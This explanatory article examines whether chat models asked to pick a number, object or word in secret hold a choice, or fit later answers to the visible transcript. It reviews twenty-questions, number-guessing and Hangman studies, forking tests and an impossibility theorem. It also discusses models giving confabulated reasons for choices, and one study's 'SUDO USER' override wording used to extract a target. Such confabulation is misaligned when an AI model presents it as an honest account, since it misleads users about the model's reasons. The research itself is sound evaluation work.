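# Retroactive coherence: when a language model's consistent answers reflect a stable internal state and when they are fitted afterwards

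## How can answers agree when nothing was decided beforehand?

Retroactive coherence occurs when a language model's answer agrees with its earlier words because the model has read those words, and no earlier internal state fixed both. A language model is a program that continues text, and chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Suppose a user asks such a product to think of an animal, asks it a dozen yes/no questions, and then asks which animal it was. The animal will often fit all twelve answers. The model may have chosen that animal at the start, or it may have chosen nothing until the end and then produced an animal that fit the answers already given. The conversation would look the same either way, so we can't tell from it which happened. This matters wherever people treat consistency as a sign of something stable underneath, such as a belief, or of an honest report of why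 the model did what it did.

"Retroactive coherence" is not an established term, but the literature has two similar ones. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses "deferred commitment" for an observer's mistake of taking a later report of a choice as proof that the choice existed earlier. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "implicit inconsistency" for cases where a model's hidden target shifts during a conversation while its visible answers stay compatible with one another. For example, the target might move from an arctic bear to a panda when every answer so far is true of both. In their number-guessing games, GPT-4o never openly contradicted itself, yet the target it named changed at least once in every dialogue. "Implicit inconsistency" presupposes a target that can drift, whereas Shkolnikov's concern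 is that the model may never have had one.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well which token comes next in a huge body of text. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. The trained model computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this conditional probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

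A chat works the same way. The software interleaves the user's messages with the model's replies, and the input for the next token is this whole transcript, including the opening instructions. Many current models also write out some reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. This reasoning is part of the transcript for as long as the software keeps feeding it back in.

The draw goes by the name of sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance it involves. The model gives every candidate token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and then turns them into probabilities:

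p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T), with the sum running over all candidates j.

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software picks the top-scoring token instead of sampling at random. Outside users can't always change this setting. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

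Chance enters when a token is sampled. According to Shkolnikov, the token history determines the model's state, the state determines the scores, and only then is a token selected. Two runs with the same transcript are therefore in the same state, so neither can contain a choice that the other lacks.

The software keeps some numbers between one token and the next, but they add no information beyond the text so far. For each token, it stores "keys" and "values", intermediate results that later tokens use, to save the time of computing them again. Fixed formulas determine these from the text, so the cache can't hold a separate secret. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, removed the cache and had the model recompute everything from scratch. On all six models they tried, the next 30 tokens were identical when the model always chose the top-scoring token.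 The models were small, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the argument depends on how the network does its arithmetic, not on its size.

It also doesn't matter much who stores the text. Usually, the model keeps no memory between calls, and the chat application re-sends the dialogue with each request, as Tufino (2026) explains for teachers in *Demystifying the oracle*. Since November 2026, developers have been able to store the conversation on Anthropic's servers and send only the new messages, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). This changes where the transcript is stored, but the model still has no private place to keep a choice.

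The same text can produce slightly different internal states on a busy server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Once the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding can evidently change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, but rounding differences seem unlikely to hold a secret choice, since they had no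 visible effect on the first 102 tokens here.

Shkolnikov turns the principle into a test that anyone who can set the temperature can run. The tester tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. The temperature is 0 until that final question and is raised only for the last reply. The tester repeats the game many times. Every game has the same transcript, and hence the same state, up to the last reply, so no game can have its own secret number, and any variation in the answers arises in the final draw.

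Forcing the model to reply "DONE" keeps the opening transcript the same in every game. If the model chose its own reply, it might open one game with "Okay, got one!" and another with "Ready when you are." Those different transcripts would produce different states, and in principle each state could make a different number more likely.

### Twenty questions with no object

The best-known version of the argument is older and comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who imagine a person playing twenty questions with a chat model. The model must think of an object without saying what it is, and the person asks yes/no questions. In their view, the model generates each answer on the fly to agree with the earlier ones, without ever committing to an object. The set of possible objects shrinks with every reply.

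Their evidence comes from regenerating the model's reply. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits every answer. If the person regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits every answer. This shouldn't happen if the model had fixed on an object from the start.

Regenerating the last reply keeps the rest of the transcript fixed, so a difference in earlier wording can't explain why the object changes. But sampling is noisy, and a model whose state leans heavily towards "lamp" will still produce "kettle" now and then. Shkolnikov saw the same thing with factual questions, where sampling sometimes returned a false answer although the model's scores favoured the true one. One odd regeneration therefore proves little, and you need many to see whether the replies cluster on one object or scatter. Even a tight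 cluster wouldn't show that the model had made a choice in this particular game, because every game with that transcript would lean the same way.

Tufino built the button into a classroom exercise. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but nothing specifies which one. In the example game, played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made, the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was relatively small, and the game ended at a lamp. The player then rewound to the question about size and asked it 16 times in all, with the same history. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice, and gave a reason to fit each answer, saying that the object was compact enough to carry or that it was typically too large. Continuing from one of the "no" answers, the player learned that the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels. This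 time it was a car. Sixteen draws from one model are only a demonstration, but they show the mechanism at work in the middle of a game, where one unlikely token led to different later answers and a different object. Teachers who saw such forks tended to ask how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning, but the exercise casts doubt on whether it picks one then at all.

People can play this way too. In *Law Without Law*, the physicist John Archibald Wheeler (1983) describes an after-dinner game in which one guest leaves the room while the others agree on a word, then returns and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When Wheeler was the guest, the others agreed not to choose a word. Each person could answer as they pleased, provided they had in mind some word that fitted their own reply and all the replies before it. The answers came quickly at first, then more and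 more slowly, until Wheeler guessed "cloud" and was told yes. "The word wasn't in the room when I came in," he told the science writer John Horgan in *Do Our Questions Create the World?*. Different questions would have led to a different word.

Wheeler used the story to illustrate measurement in quantum physics, but its lesson doesn't depend on the physics. Honest answers from a roomful of people can converge on a word that nobody chose. The long wait, the smiles and the growing hesitation were hints of a trick, but none of them would appear in a written record of the questions and answers.

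### Eight objects and a coin

In a small enough game, we can count every case and work out exactly how much consistency proves. Suppose there are eight objects and three yes/no traits, and each combination of traits belongs to exactly one object.

| Object | Alive? | Heavier than a person? | Belongs in water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | yes | yes | yes |
| Elephant | yes | yes | no |
| Goldfish | yes | no | yes |
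| Mouse | yes | no | no |
| Ferry | no | yes | yes |
| Bus | no | yes | no |
| Fish hook | no | no | yes |
| Pencil | no | no | no |

A player who has secretly written "goldfish" on a card answers yes, no, yes. The answers are consistent and point to the goldfish. Another player has no card and flips a coin for each answer. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, and each outcome is a row of the table, so this player's answers are also always consistent and point to exactly one object. Consistency here is therefore no evidence that a player had an object in mind beforehand.

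The obvious fix is to ask a question whose answer follows from the earlier answers, such as "Is it a vehicle?" The vehicles in this list are the ferry and the bus, the only objects that are not alive and are heavier than a person. After yes, no, yes, the answer has to be no. The card-holder gets this right, while the coin-flipper gets it right half the time. The coin-flipper would answer ten such questions correctly in only one game out of 1,024 on average.

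A player without a card can instead reread the record before each reply. After yes, no, yes, this player works out that only the goldfish fits, and answers no. This works for any number of questions. Call the objects compatible with every answer so far the feasible set. As long as the set has at least one member, the player can give the answer that is true of that member, which keeps it in the set. The player therefore never gets stuck, and doesn't need to prefer one member over another until only one is left. Wheeler's dinner guests followed this rule.

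Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on all this. It multiplies the odds that the player held a choice by a single ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(consistent | choice held) / P(consistent | no choice held)

For the three opening questions, the ratio is 1 divided by 1, so the odds don't change. The vehicle question gives a ratio of 2 against a coin-flipper and 1 against a rereader. The ratio can also fall below 1. If card-holders sometimes misremember their card and stay consistent in 95% of games, while careful rereaders do so in 99% (both figures are invented), a consistent record is very slight evidence that the player is a rereader.

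Consistent answers can be weak evidence that a player holds a card, because a player without one may be either a coin-flipper, who answers at random, or a rereader, who checks the earlier answers and stays consistent with them. Suppose an observer thinks that a player without a card is a rereader with probability w and a coin-flipper otherwise. After k questions whose answers are already settled by earlier ones, the chance of a clean record without a card is w + (1 − w)/2ᵏ. This never falls below w, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a held card never rises above 1/w, however many questions are asked. At w = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11. For a language model, w should start high because the earlier answers are part of the input for every new token. It stays below 1 because models do misread their transcripts and contradict themselves. A model that gets better at reading its own transcript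 will look more consistent whether or not it holds a choice.

### Three sources of agreement, two kinds of check

"No choice held" is still too broad a category, because a player who hasn't chosen anything can also agree with earlier answers out of habit. Agreement has at least three possible sources.

A run-specific choice is one that the player fixes before anyone asks about it. It can differ between runs of the game but stays the same within each run, like the word on the card. A disposition is a tendency stored in the trained weights that yields the same answer whenever the question comes up, such as a preference for the number 7. The third possibility is fitting to the transcript, as the rereader does, which produces retroactive coherence. A disposition is easy to mistake for a choice. Shkolnikov notes that even if a model strongly favours one number when someone finally asks, this doesn't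 show that it picked that number at the start of the game.

A disposition and later fitting can also both shape the answers in one game. In Tufino's game, fourteen of sixteen answers were "yes", which looks like a disposition towards small household things. After one of the two "no" answers, the model fitted what followed to that answer and ended up with a car.

Every consistency test so far in the eight-object game has been a same-context check, meaning that the player can see its earlier answers. All three sources pass this check. In a separate-context check, the player answers each question without seeing its other answers, much as a detective interviews two witnesses in different rooms. This is easy to do with a language model, because anyone who can copy the transcript can fork the conversation, which means copying it at some point and continuing each copy separately.

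With the eight objects, the first answer, "alive: yes", leaves four candidates: whale, elephant, goldfish and mouse. If we fork the game there and ask each of two copies to name the object, the card-holder says "goldfish" in both. A player with no card who picks evenly among the four names the same object in both copies a quarter of the time. Agreement between two copies therefore multiplies the odds of a held choice by 4, and agreement among three multiplies them by 16. Asking more questions within one conversation did not change the odds of a held choice relative to a rereader.

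The fork has to happen while several candidates still fit the answers. After the third answer only the goldfish is left, so every copy of a rereader names it too, and the check can't distinguish a rereader from an agent with a real secret. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a study of agents with private memory, avoids this problem by forking the game at a chosen point and testing several candidates that fit everything said so far. One copy must reveal its secret, and each of the others gets a yes/no question about one of these candidates. An agent with a real secret should say yes to the word it revealed and no to the rest. A rereader can't make this distinction, because every candidate fits the record.

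A player with a fixed disposition can pass even this test. If it always names the goldfish when the goldfish is still possible, it will do so in every copy, even though it has no card and chose nothing beforehand. Detecting this habit requires starting the game afresh several times. If players with cards draw them evenly from the eight objects, two fresh games will share an object one time in eight, whereas a player with this habit will name the goldfish in both.

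| Source of agreement | Later question in the same conversation | Copies forked while several candidates remain | Fresh runs of the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-specific choice | agrees | agree | can differ |
| Disposition | agrees | agree | agree |
| Fitting to the transcript | agrees | can differ | can differ |

For a language model, the top row applies only if the choice has been recorded. Two runs with identical transcripts are in identical states, so their choices can differ only if the difference is recorded somewhere. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues mention the easy remedy, which is to let the model write its object down, either in a monologue the user doesn't see or in coded form in the open conversation. If every copy of a model gives the same answer without such a record, the answer reflects a disposition.

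## Does a model told to choose something in secret hold a choice?

The evidence so far suggests that a model told to choose something in secret usually doesn't hold a choice. Researchers have told language models to pick a number or an object secretly, then checked whether their later answers fit a single pick. Most of the time the answers don't. When they do, a habit or a careful reading of the conversation explains them about as well as a secret pick would. Yet models stick to a choice almost perfectly once someone has written it into the transcript.

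### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, played a number-guessing game with 17 models from 2024 and 2025. These included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama models, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The user asks the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. A reply with fixed wording confirms that the model has thought of one. The user then asks a yes-or-no question about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" Each model played 200 separate games for each of the ten numbers, with one question per game.

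Nobody can look up the hidden number, but arithmetic constrains the answers of anyone who has one. Write P(x = i) for the chance that the hidden number is i. An honest player who hears "Is it i?" says yes exactly when the number is i, so the chance of a yes to that question is also P(x = i). Adding up all ten questions gives

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1,

because the hidden number must be one of the ten. The player doesn't have to choose evenly. Someone who thinks of 7 in half of all games, and of 3 or 8 in a quarter each, will say yes to those three numbers at rates of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the total is still 1. The proof does assume that the player holds exactly one number, answers honestly, and picks the number independently of the question.

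Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, far below the correct total of 1. Seven of those, including two of the three versions of GPT-4o, never said yes to any number in 2,000 attempts, which would be impossible for an honest player who had chosen a number. Reasoning didn't reliably help, as o3-mini reached 0.205 and DeepSeek-R1 0.64. Only three models came close to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 1.085 and Llama-3.1-405B 1.195. With 200 answers per question, the sampling error on that GPT-4o version's total is about 0.06, so its result is compatible with exactly 1.

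Huang and colleagues attribute the low totals to the odds. Any particular guess is right only one time in ten, so a model that predicts the most likely answer will say no. Their results for the August version of GPT-4o don't fit this explanation very well. They repeated the game with the numbers 1 to n for several values of n, and a player who had chosen a number and answered honestly would score 1 every time.

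| Numbers to choose from (n) | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

When the model was told to choose between two numbers, each guess had an even chance of being right, but the model always said no to both. With three numbers, it said yes more than twice as often as it should have. The totals of 0.92 with seven numbers and 1.085 with ten are close to the correct total of 1, but they look like luck, because the total was about 2 with nine numbers and almost 0 with twenty.

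A total of 1 doesn't show that the model has chosen a number, either. A player with nothing in mind who randomly says yes 10% of the time to each of the ten questions would also have a total of 1. A player who says yes to 7 and no to everything else in every game, out of habit, would have the same total. The August version of GPT-4o was somewhere between the two. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of copies, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, and rarely to any other number. At a temperature of 0.1, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of copies, and the total was 0.985. Huang and colleagues suggest that testers could use the total to spot a machine posing as a person, but Llama-3.1-8B would pass that test.

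A stricter version of the test counts the yeses within each game. One game is copied ten times, and each copy is asked about a different number. A player who holds a number will say yes exactly once. A player who says yes at random one time in ten will do this in only 39% of games, and will give no yeses in 35% and several in 26%. GPT-4o's measured rates at temperature 1 imply exactly one yes in about 49% of games, none in 24% and several in 27%. This version of GPT-4o therefore fails the stricter test with ten numbers, even though its total number of yeses looks right.

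The fixed opening strengthens the case further, because all 2,000 copies of a model's game are in the same state until the question arrives. If that state held a number, it would be the same number in every copy. An honest model would then say yes to that number every time and never to any other, but the rate of yes answers for 7 was 60.5%.

### The pull towards 7

When the models in this test said yes, they heavily favoured 7. People also favour 7. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites psychological studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people picked 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9.

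Ansari measured the habit in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by calculating the probability of each answer instead of drawing samples. For each number, the method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell it, then multiplies by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last step, the probability of "1" would include longer answers that begin with 1, such as 17. The full calculation gives the model's exact distribution over the numbers for a given prompt. When the prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. These models had all been through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

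Tuning can concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one number. With a range of 1 to 30, Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of about 3% before tuning, roughly an equal share, and more than 99.9% after. The favourite differs between models, and Qwen3-1.7B put 99.3% on 15. Ansari got these figures with a prefill, meaning that the word "Answer:" was placed in the model's turn for it. In all 15 models that Ansari could compare before and after tuning, the probability was spread less evenly afterwards.

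These are dispositions stored in the weights. If we told the tuned Gemma model to think of a number from 1 to 30 and then asked a hundred separate copies to name it, all of them might well answer 17, even though no number had been chosen separately in each game.

A disposition can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 in 97% of calls. In Huang and colleagues' game, two versions of GPT-4o never answered yes to 7. The two teams may have used different versions, but the gap is very wide. Apparently a model can give 7 nearly every time it is asked for a number and still answer no when someone guesses 7. So a total near 0 shows only that a model's yes/no answers don't come from a favourite number, and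 the model may still have one.

The preference can also extend to more than one number. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it said 37 in 52% of calls. A model that says 37 after 42 is ruled out could easily look as if it had chosen 37 from the start.

### 250 questions about one object

Huang and colleagues also tested consistency within a single long conversation. The model is told to think of an object, and a program then asks up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. The questions draw on 60 reference objects, ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The game ends early if no object could fit all the answers, for instance if one answer makes the object heavier than an elephant and a later one makes it lighter than a cat.

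A player who has an object in mind only has to compare it with the object in each question, so the two-hundredth question is no harder than the second. A player without one has to check each answer against everything said before, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached 250 questions without a contradiction in 27 of its 200 games.

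This looks like what we'd expect from players without an object. If so, players with an object should do far better, and Huang and colleagues tested this too. In some games they told GPT-4o which object it had and repeated this at every step. In others they gave it the correct rankings for all five properties, with or without an object.

| | No object given | Object given at every step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
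| No rankings given | 13.5% | 21% | 1.6 |
| Rankings given | 3% | 27.5% | 9.2 |

The percentages are the share of games that reached 250 questions without a contradiction. To use them as evidence, we can treat the games with a given object as examples of the model holding a choice, and the games without one as examples of it not holding a choice. The second assumption is reasonable because the games without a given object all open with the same words, so none of them can have its own object. By Bayes' rule, reaching 250 questions without a contradiction then multiplies the odds that the model holds an object by 21/13.5, or about 1.6. An observer who thought this was 50% likely before the game would now think it 61% likely.

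That is very little to learn from 250 questions. With 200 games of each kind, the 95% interval around 1.6 runs from about 1.0 to 2.4, so a clean game might be no evidence at all. A contradiction is even weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 79/86.5, or 0.91, and takes the same observer from 50% to 48%.

When the prompt includes the rankings, a game without contradictions is much stronger evidence that GPT-4o has an object. The likelihood ratio is about 9, with an interval of roughly 4 to 21, so an observer who thought this 50% likely would move to 90%. Most of the change comes from GPT-4o's pass rate without an object, which fell from 13.5% to 3%. Huang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the contradictions come from drifting logic, not from ignorance about which object is heavier. That seems plausible, though the rankings also made the prompt longer, which may have caused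 some of the drop.

The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is retaining a hidden object, but its own results are evidence against this. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the object was restated at every step and the rankings were in view. It didn't have to retain the object in those games, so most of its failures must have another cause. Occasional mistakes would be enough to explain them. A player who knows the object but makes a game-ending mistake on one question in 200 will get through 250 questions only 29% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's best result.

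The ratios also come from GPT-4o and may not carry over to stronger models. In the eight-object game, a player who reread the record perfectly could not be told apart from one with a card. GPT-4o rereads poorly over 250 questions, which is why the ratio can reach 9. For a newer model that made no mistakes with or without an object, the ratio would be 1.

### A magic trick with no numbers

The third task adapts a magician's routine in which a volunteer rearranges and discards numbers in their head, and two numbers match at the end. The player thinks of four numbers and repeats the list, so that 4, 9, 2, 6 becomes 4 9 2 6 4 9 2 6. The player then moves some numbers from the front to the end. Moving one gives 9 2 6 4 9 2 6 4. Next, the player moves the first three numbers somewhere into the middle, which leaves one 4 at the front and the other at the back. The player sets the front 4 aside,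 then discards six of the seven numbers left, in an order that always spares the 4 at the back. The user asks for the last remaining number and the one set aside. These match for any starting numbers, so the experimenters can score the answer without knowing which numbers the player chose.

Without written reasoning, the models usually failed. Llama-3.1-405B had the most matches, 39 in 150 games, and GPT-4o-mini had none. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3 from 4 matches to 48. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini matched in 145 games and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

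DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is a clear example of retroactive coherence. In this protocol, the model's earlier replies have fixed wording ("Okay! I've got 4 numbers") and don't contain any numbers, so it had nothing to remember. When the last question came, it could make up four numbers in its reasoning, run the whole routine on them and report the result. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, since the reasoning text replaces the hidden memory that the task would otherwise require. A user who saw only the final answer would have good reason to think that the model had followed along from the start.

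A model can also produce a match without doing any arithmetic. The user asks for both numbers in one message, so the model can give one number and then repeat it. Favoring a particular number also makes chance matches more likely. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7, and two independent guesses that are each 7 half the time will match in at least a quarter of games. The high scores therefore don't show that a model held the numbers in mind, though the low scores do show that most models can't do the routine without writing it out.

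### Did the target drift, or was there never one?

A model could also change its target without contradicting itself, so counting contradictions would miss the change. To detect such changes, Luo and colleagues asked the model for its target throughout the game. The model sees ten numbers, indexed 0 to 9, and secretly picks one. A second model then asks yes/no questions. After each answer, the experimenters copy the conversation and ask for the index of the chosen number in the copy, so one report can't influence the next. They set the model's temperature to 0, except in some reasoning versions that didn't allow it, so random sampling doesn't explain most of the changes in its reports.

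GPT-4o changed its reported target on 43% of turns when the targets were numbers and on 23% when they were entities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning, named a different number on every turn but a different entity on only 12% of turns. Reasoning made some models change their reported targets more often and others less often.

The claim that GPT-4o did this without contradicting itself relies on reading its score of 0 in number guessing as the share of dialogues in which another model, acting as judge, detected a contradiction. Luo and colleagues define the score as the share of dialogues with no violation, which would mean that GPT-4o contradicted itself in every dialogue. But their results table marks lower scores as better, and their text says that reasoning reduced DeepSeek-v3.1's violations, where its score fell from 81% to 29%, so the stated definition must be reversed.

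If a model had no target and picked afresh each time, evenly among the k numbers still possible, its report would change with probability 1 − 1/k. That is 90% with ten numbers left and 50% with two. GPT-4o changed its report less often than this for most of the game, so its reports had some stability. But a model with no target would also show some stability at temperature 0, because it names whichever number scores highest, and one more question and answer often won't change which number that is.

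Luo and colleagues also showed that a model can report its target stably without answering consistently, and vice versa. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its later reports close to its first one, and the share of turns on which its target changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every dialogue. When they trained it on dialogues without contradictions, with the ordinary objective of predicting the right words, contradictions fell to 14% of dialogues but the target still changed on 32% of turns. If both behaviours came from a single stored target, we'd expect them to improve together.

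Luo and colleagues interpret the reports as the model's internal belief and changes in them as drift in that belief. Shkolnikov objects that the reports show deferred commitment, because asking which number the model chose adds text to the transcript. The model then computes a new state from the longer text, and its answer reflects that state, which needn't match anything present before the question. This is true even at temperature 0, where sampling isn't random.

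To test the objection, Shkolnikov ran a similar game on two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt lists ten numbered options and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software, rather than the model, writes that reply and the answers to the five yes/no questions that follow. At six points in the game, the software copies the state, asks which option the model chose, and reads off the probability of each of the ten options instead of sampling an answer.

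When the instructions did not specify a choice, the probability was spread across the options and the reports changed from one point to the next, much as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Shkolnikov then added a sentence to the opening instructions saying that the secret choice for this game was option 8. Option 8 received about 99.9% of the probability, and the reports almost stopped changing. When the question asked for the two-digit number listed at the chosen option instead of the option's index, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

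This comparison alone shows only that the models can use a secret stated in their instructions. Luo and colleagues had already found that targets stay put when the context states them. In a further condition, closer to the question here, Shkolnikov let the model name an option by ordinary sampling and left that option in the conversation history. The model's later answers favoured its own earlier pick in about 99% of copies. So these models can keep to a choice of their own, provided it is written in the conversation.

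After the model named an option, its explanation for the choice also fitted that option. Such an explanation can be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of a reason that played no part in the choice. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, the model repeated that reason. Shkolnikov raises the same objection to studies that treat a model's later answer as proof that an earlier one was a lie.

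The scripted answers limit what we can learn from the late reports. Two of the five questions rule out every option except number 8, so a model that holds no choice should name 8 by the end because nothing else fits. Shkolnikov illustrates the drift with the reports 3, 7, 1, 8, which end on the only option still possible. The early reports are the useful ones because all ten options are still open then.

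The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Luo and colleagues' instructions mention a "SUDO USER" whose request overrides every other rule, and this user asks for the target. Shkolnikov tried that wording alongside neutral questions and found that it changed the reports mainly when no choice had been established. The wording should make little difference if the model is reading out a stored target, but it could easily change the answer if nothing is stored.

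Part of Luo and colleagues' interpretation still holds. They define a belief as a distribution over the ten candidates, and the distribution that the question brings out does change as the game goes on. But the evidence doesn't support their further assumption that the model had an original target and moved away from it, because the data would look the same if it never had one.

### What identical transcripts leave open

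Every game that reaches "DONE" has the same transcript, so the model can't hold a choice that varies from game to game, whatever the measurements show. It could still hold a choice that is the same in every game.

The argument doesn't rule out that the instruction to choose secretly puts the model into a state that already favours a particular number, such as 7, in every game. The scattered answers in the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 games count against a strong favourite, but they can't rule out a weak one. The answers of the tuned Gemma model that gives 17 more than 99.9% of the probability might not scatter at all.

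A fixed favourite like this resembles a held choice in some ways. The model would give the same answer at every point in the game, and the favourite could influence its yes/no answers. But it isn't much of a secret, because anyone with access to the model could learn it by starting a new game and asking. The instruction to choose also makes little difference, since the model would probably have named the same number if someone had simply asked for one.

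In one condition of Shkolnikov's design, the prompt says only "Pick one of them" and doesn't mention secrecy or the questions. If a model's reports after a secret choice have the same distribution as its answers to this plain request, the instruction to choose secretly has probably added nothing. Shuffling the list shows whether a model keeps naming the same option, such as the number 47, or the same position, such as the eighth.

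Some answers stay the same because the question allows few alternatives. Students who played Tufino's guessing game asked why a model that draws its words at random keeps giving the same solution to a standard physics exercise. Tufino answered that the exercise constrains the next words so tightly that nearly all the probability falls on one path, whereas "I am thinking of an object" hardly constrains them at all. For a tuned model, a request for a number from 1 to 10 can be almost as constraining as the physics exercise, even though it seems as open as the guessing game.

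None of these checks shows when a preference arises. A model that answers 7 in every copy may have favoured 7 by the time it wrote "DONE", or the preference may have formed only as it read the question. Its answers would be the same in both cases. More questions can't settle this, because each one adds text and produces a new state. Researchers would have to look at the activations, the numbers computed inside the network, when the model wrote "DONE". Shkolnikov doesn't deny that something like a target could be there, and points to studies that recover information from a model's activations as the right kind of evidence. A target that differs from game to game must also be stored somewhere, and *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* presents an impossibility theorem for chat systems without private memory.

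## Can a chat system keep a hidden choice at all?

A chat system can keep a hidden choice if its software stores the choice out of the user's sight and gives it back to the model on later turns. Many models now work this way by default because the software feeds their earlier reasoning back to them. Without such a record, the system can at most have the same fixed answer in every game.

### A proof with two words

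*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* sets out to prove a limit of this kind. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows one blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in each correct letter wherever it occurs. The paper calls such a game a private-state interactive task. The host picks a secret at the start, and a fixed rule determines the correct reply to each message, given the secret and the conversation so far.

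The proof is about public-only chat agents, which choose their replies from the visible conversation alone:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the player's latest message, Hₜ₋₁ is everything said before it, and π gives the probability of each possible reply yₜ. A chat model fits this definition if it writes no hidden reasoning, or if the software discards the reasoning after each turn.

A good host's replies should all be correct for one fixed secret, and they should leave at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle which one it is. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

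Suppose the dictionary contains only CAT and COT. The host has shown three blanks, so both words are still possible, and the player guesses A. The host should write A in the middle blank if the secret is CAT and say that there is no A if it is COT. A public-only agent sees the same blanks and the same guess in both cases, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both. It therefore can't be reliable for both words, because it would have to show the A every time when the secret is CAT and never when it is COT.

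Answering at random doesn't help. Say the secret is CAT with probability p, and the agent shows the A with probability q. Its chance of a correct reply is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p. If the two words are equally likely, the agent is right half the time whatever it does. The argument extends to a full dictionary, because any two words of the same length differ at some position, and a guess at the letter in that position calls for two different replies.

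### The agent that always picks CAT

The proof requires the same agent to answer correctly both when the secret is CAT and when it is COT. For an agent that always picks CAT, the secret is never COT. It can show the A every time using only the visible conversation, and both words fit the blanks until the player guesses a vowel. The paper's definitions only require the agent's replies to match some fixed secret, so this agent has both properties and the theorem is false as worded.

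The proof establishes that no public-only agent can reply correctly for every possible secret. Like the argument from identical transcripts, it rules out an unrecorded choice specific to one run, but not a disposition.

It also doesn't rule out a secret that the agent records in code, for instance by opening with "Okay, got one!" for CAT and "Ready when you are" for COT. A player who didn't know the code would still be left with two possibilities.

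The theorem also can't exclude a system that decodes deterministically, at temperature 0. The weights and the transcript then fix every reply, and *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* accepts in an appendix that a fixed prompt would always lead to the same secret. But determinism doesn't give the model a secret. Every guess changes the transcript, so the model might name PLANET after one set of guesses and PUZZLE after another. To hold PLANET, it would have to reply as PLANET requires whatever the player guessed. GPT-4o fell far short of this in Luo and colleagues' number game, where its reported target kept changing even at temperature 0.

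A host with no secret also meets the paper's definition of consistency in any one finished game if they reread the record before each reply. We can detect that the secret is missing only by comparing several continuations of the same game.

### One reveal and five questions

The paper makes this comparison with the forking test described earlier, in which one copy reveals the secret and the others answer yes/no questions about candidates. Here a scripted player guesses letters for four turns before the fork. The candidates are the revealed word and four others that still fit, and the host passes if it says yes only to the revealed word.

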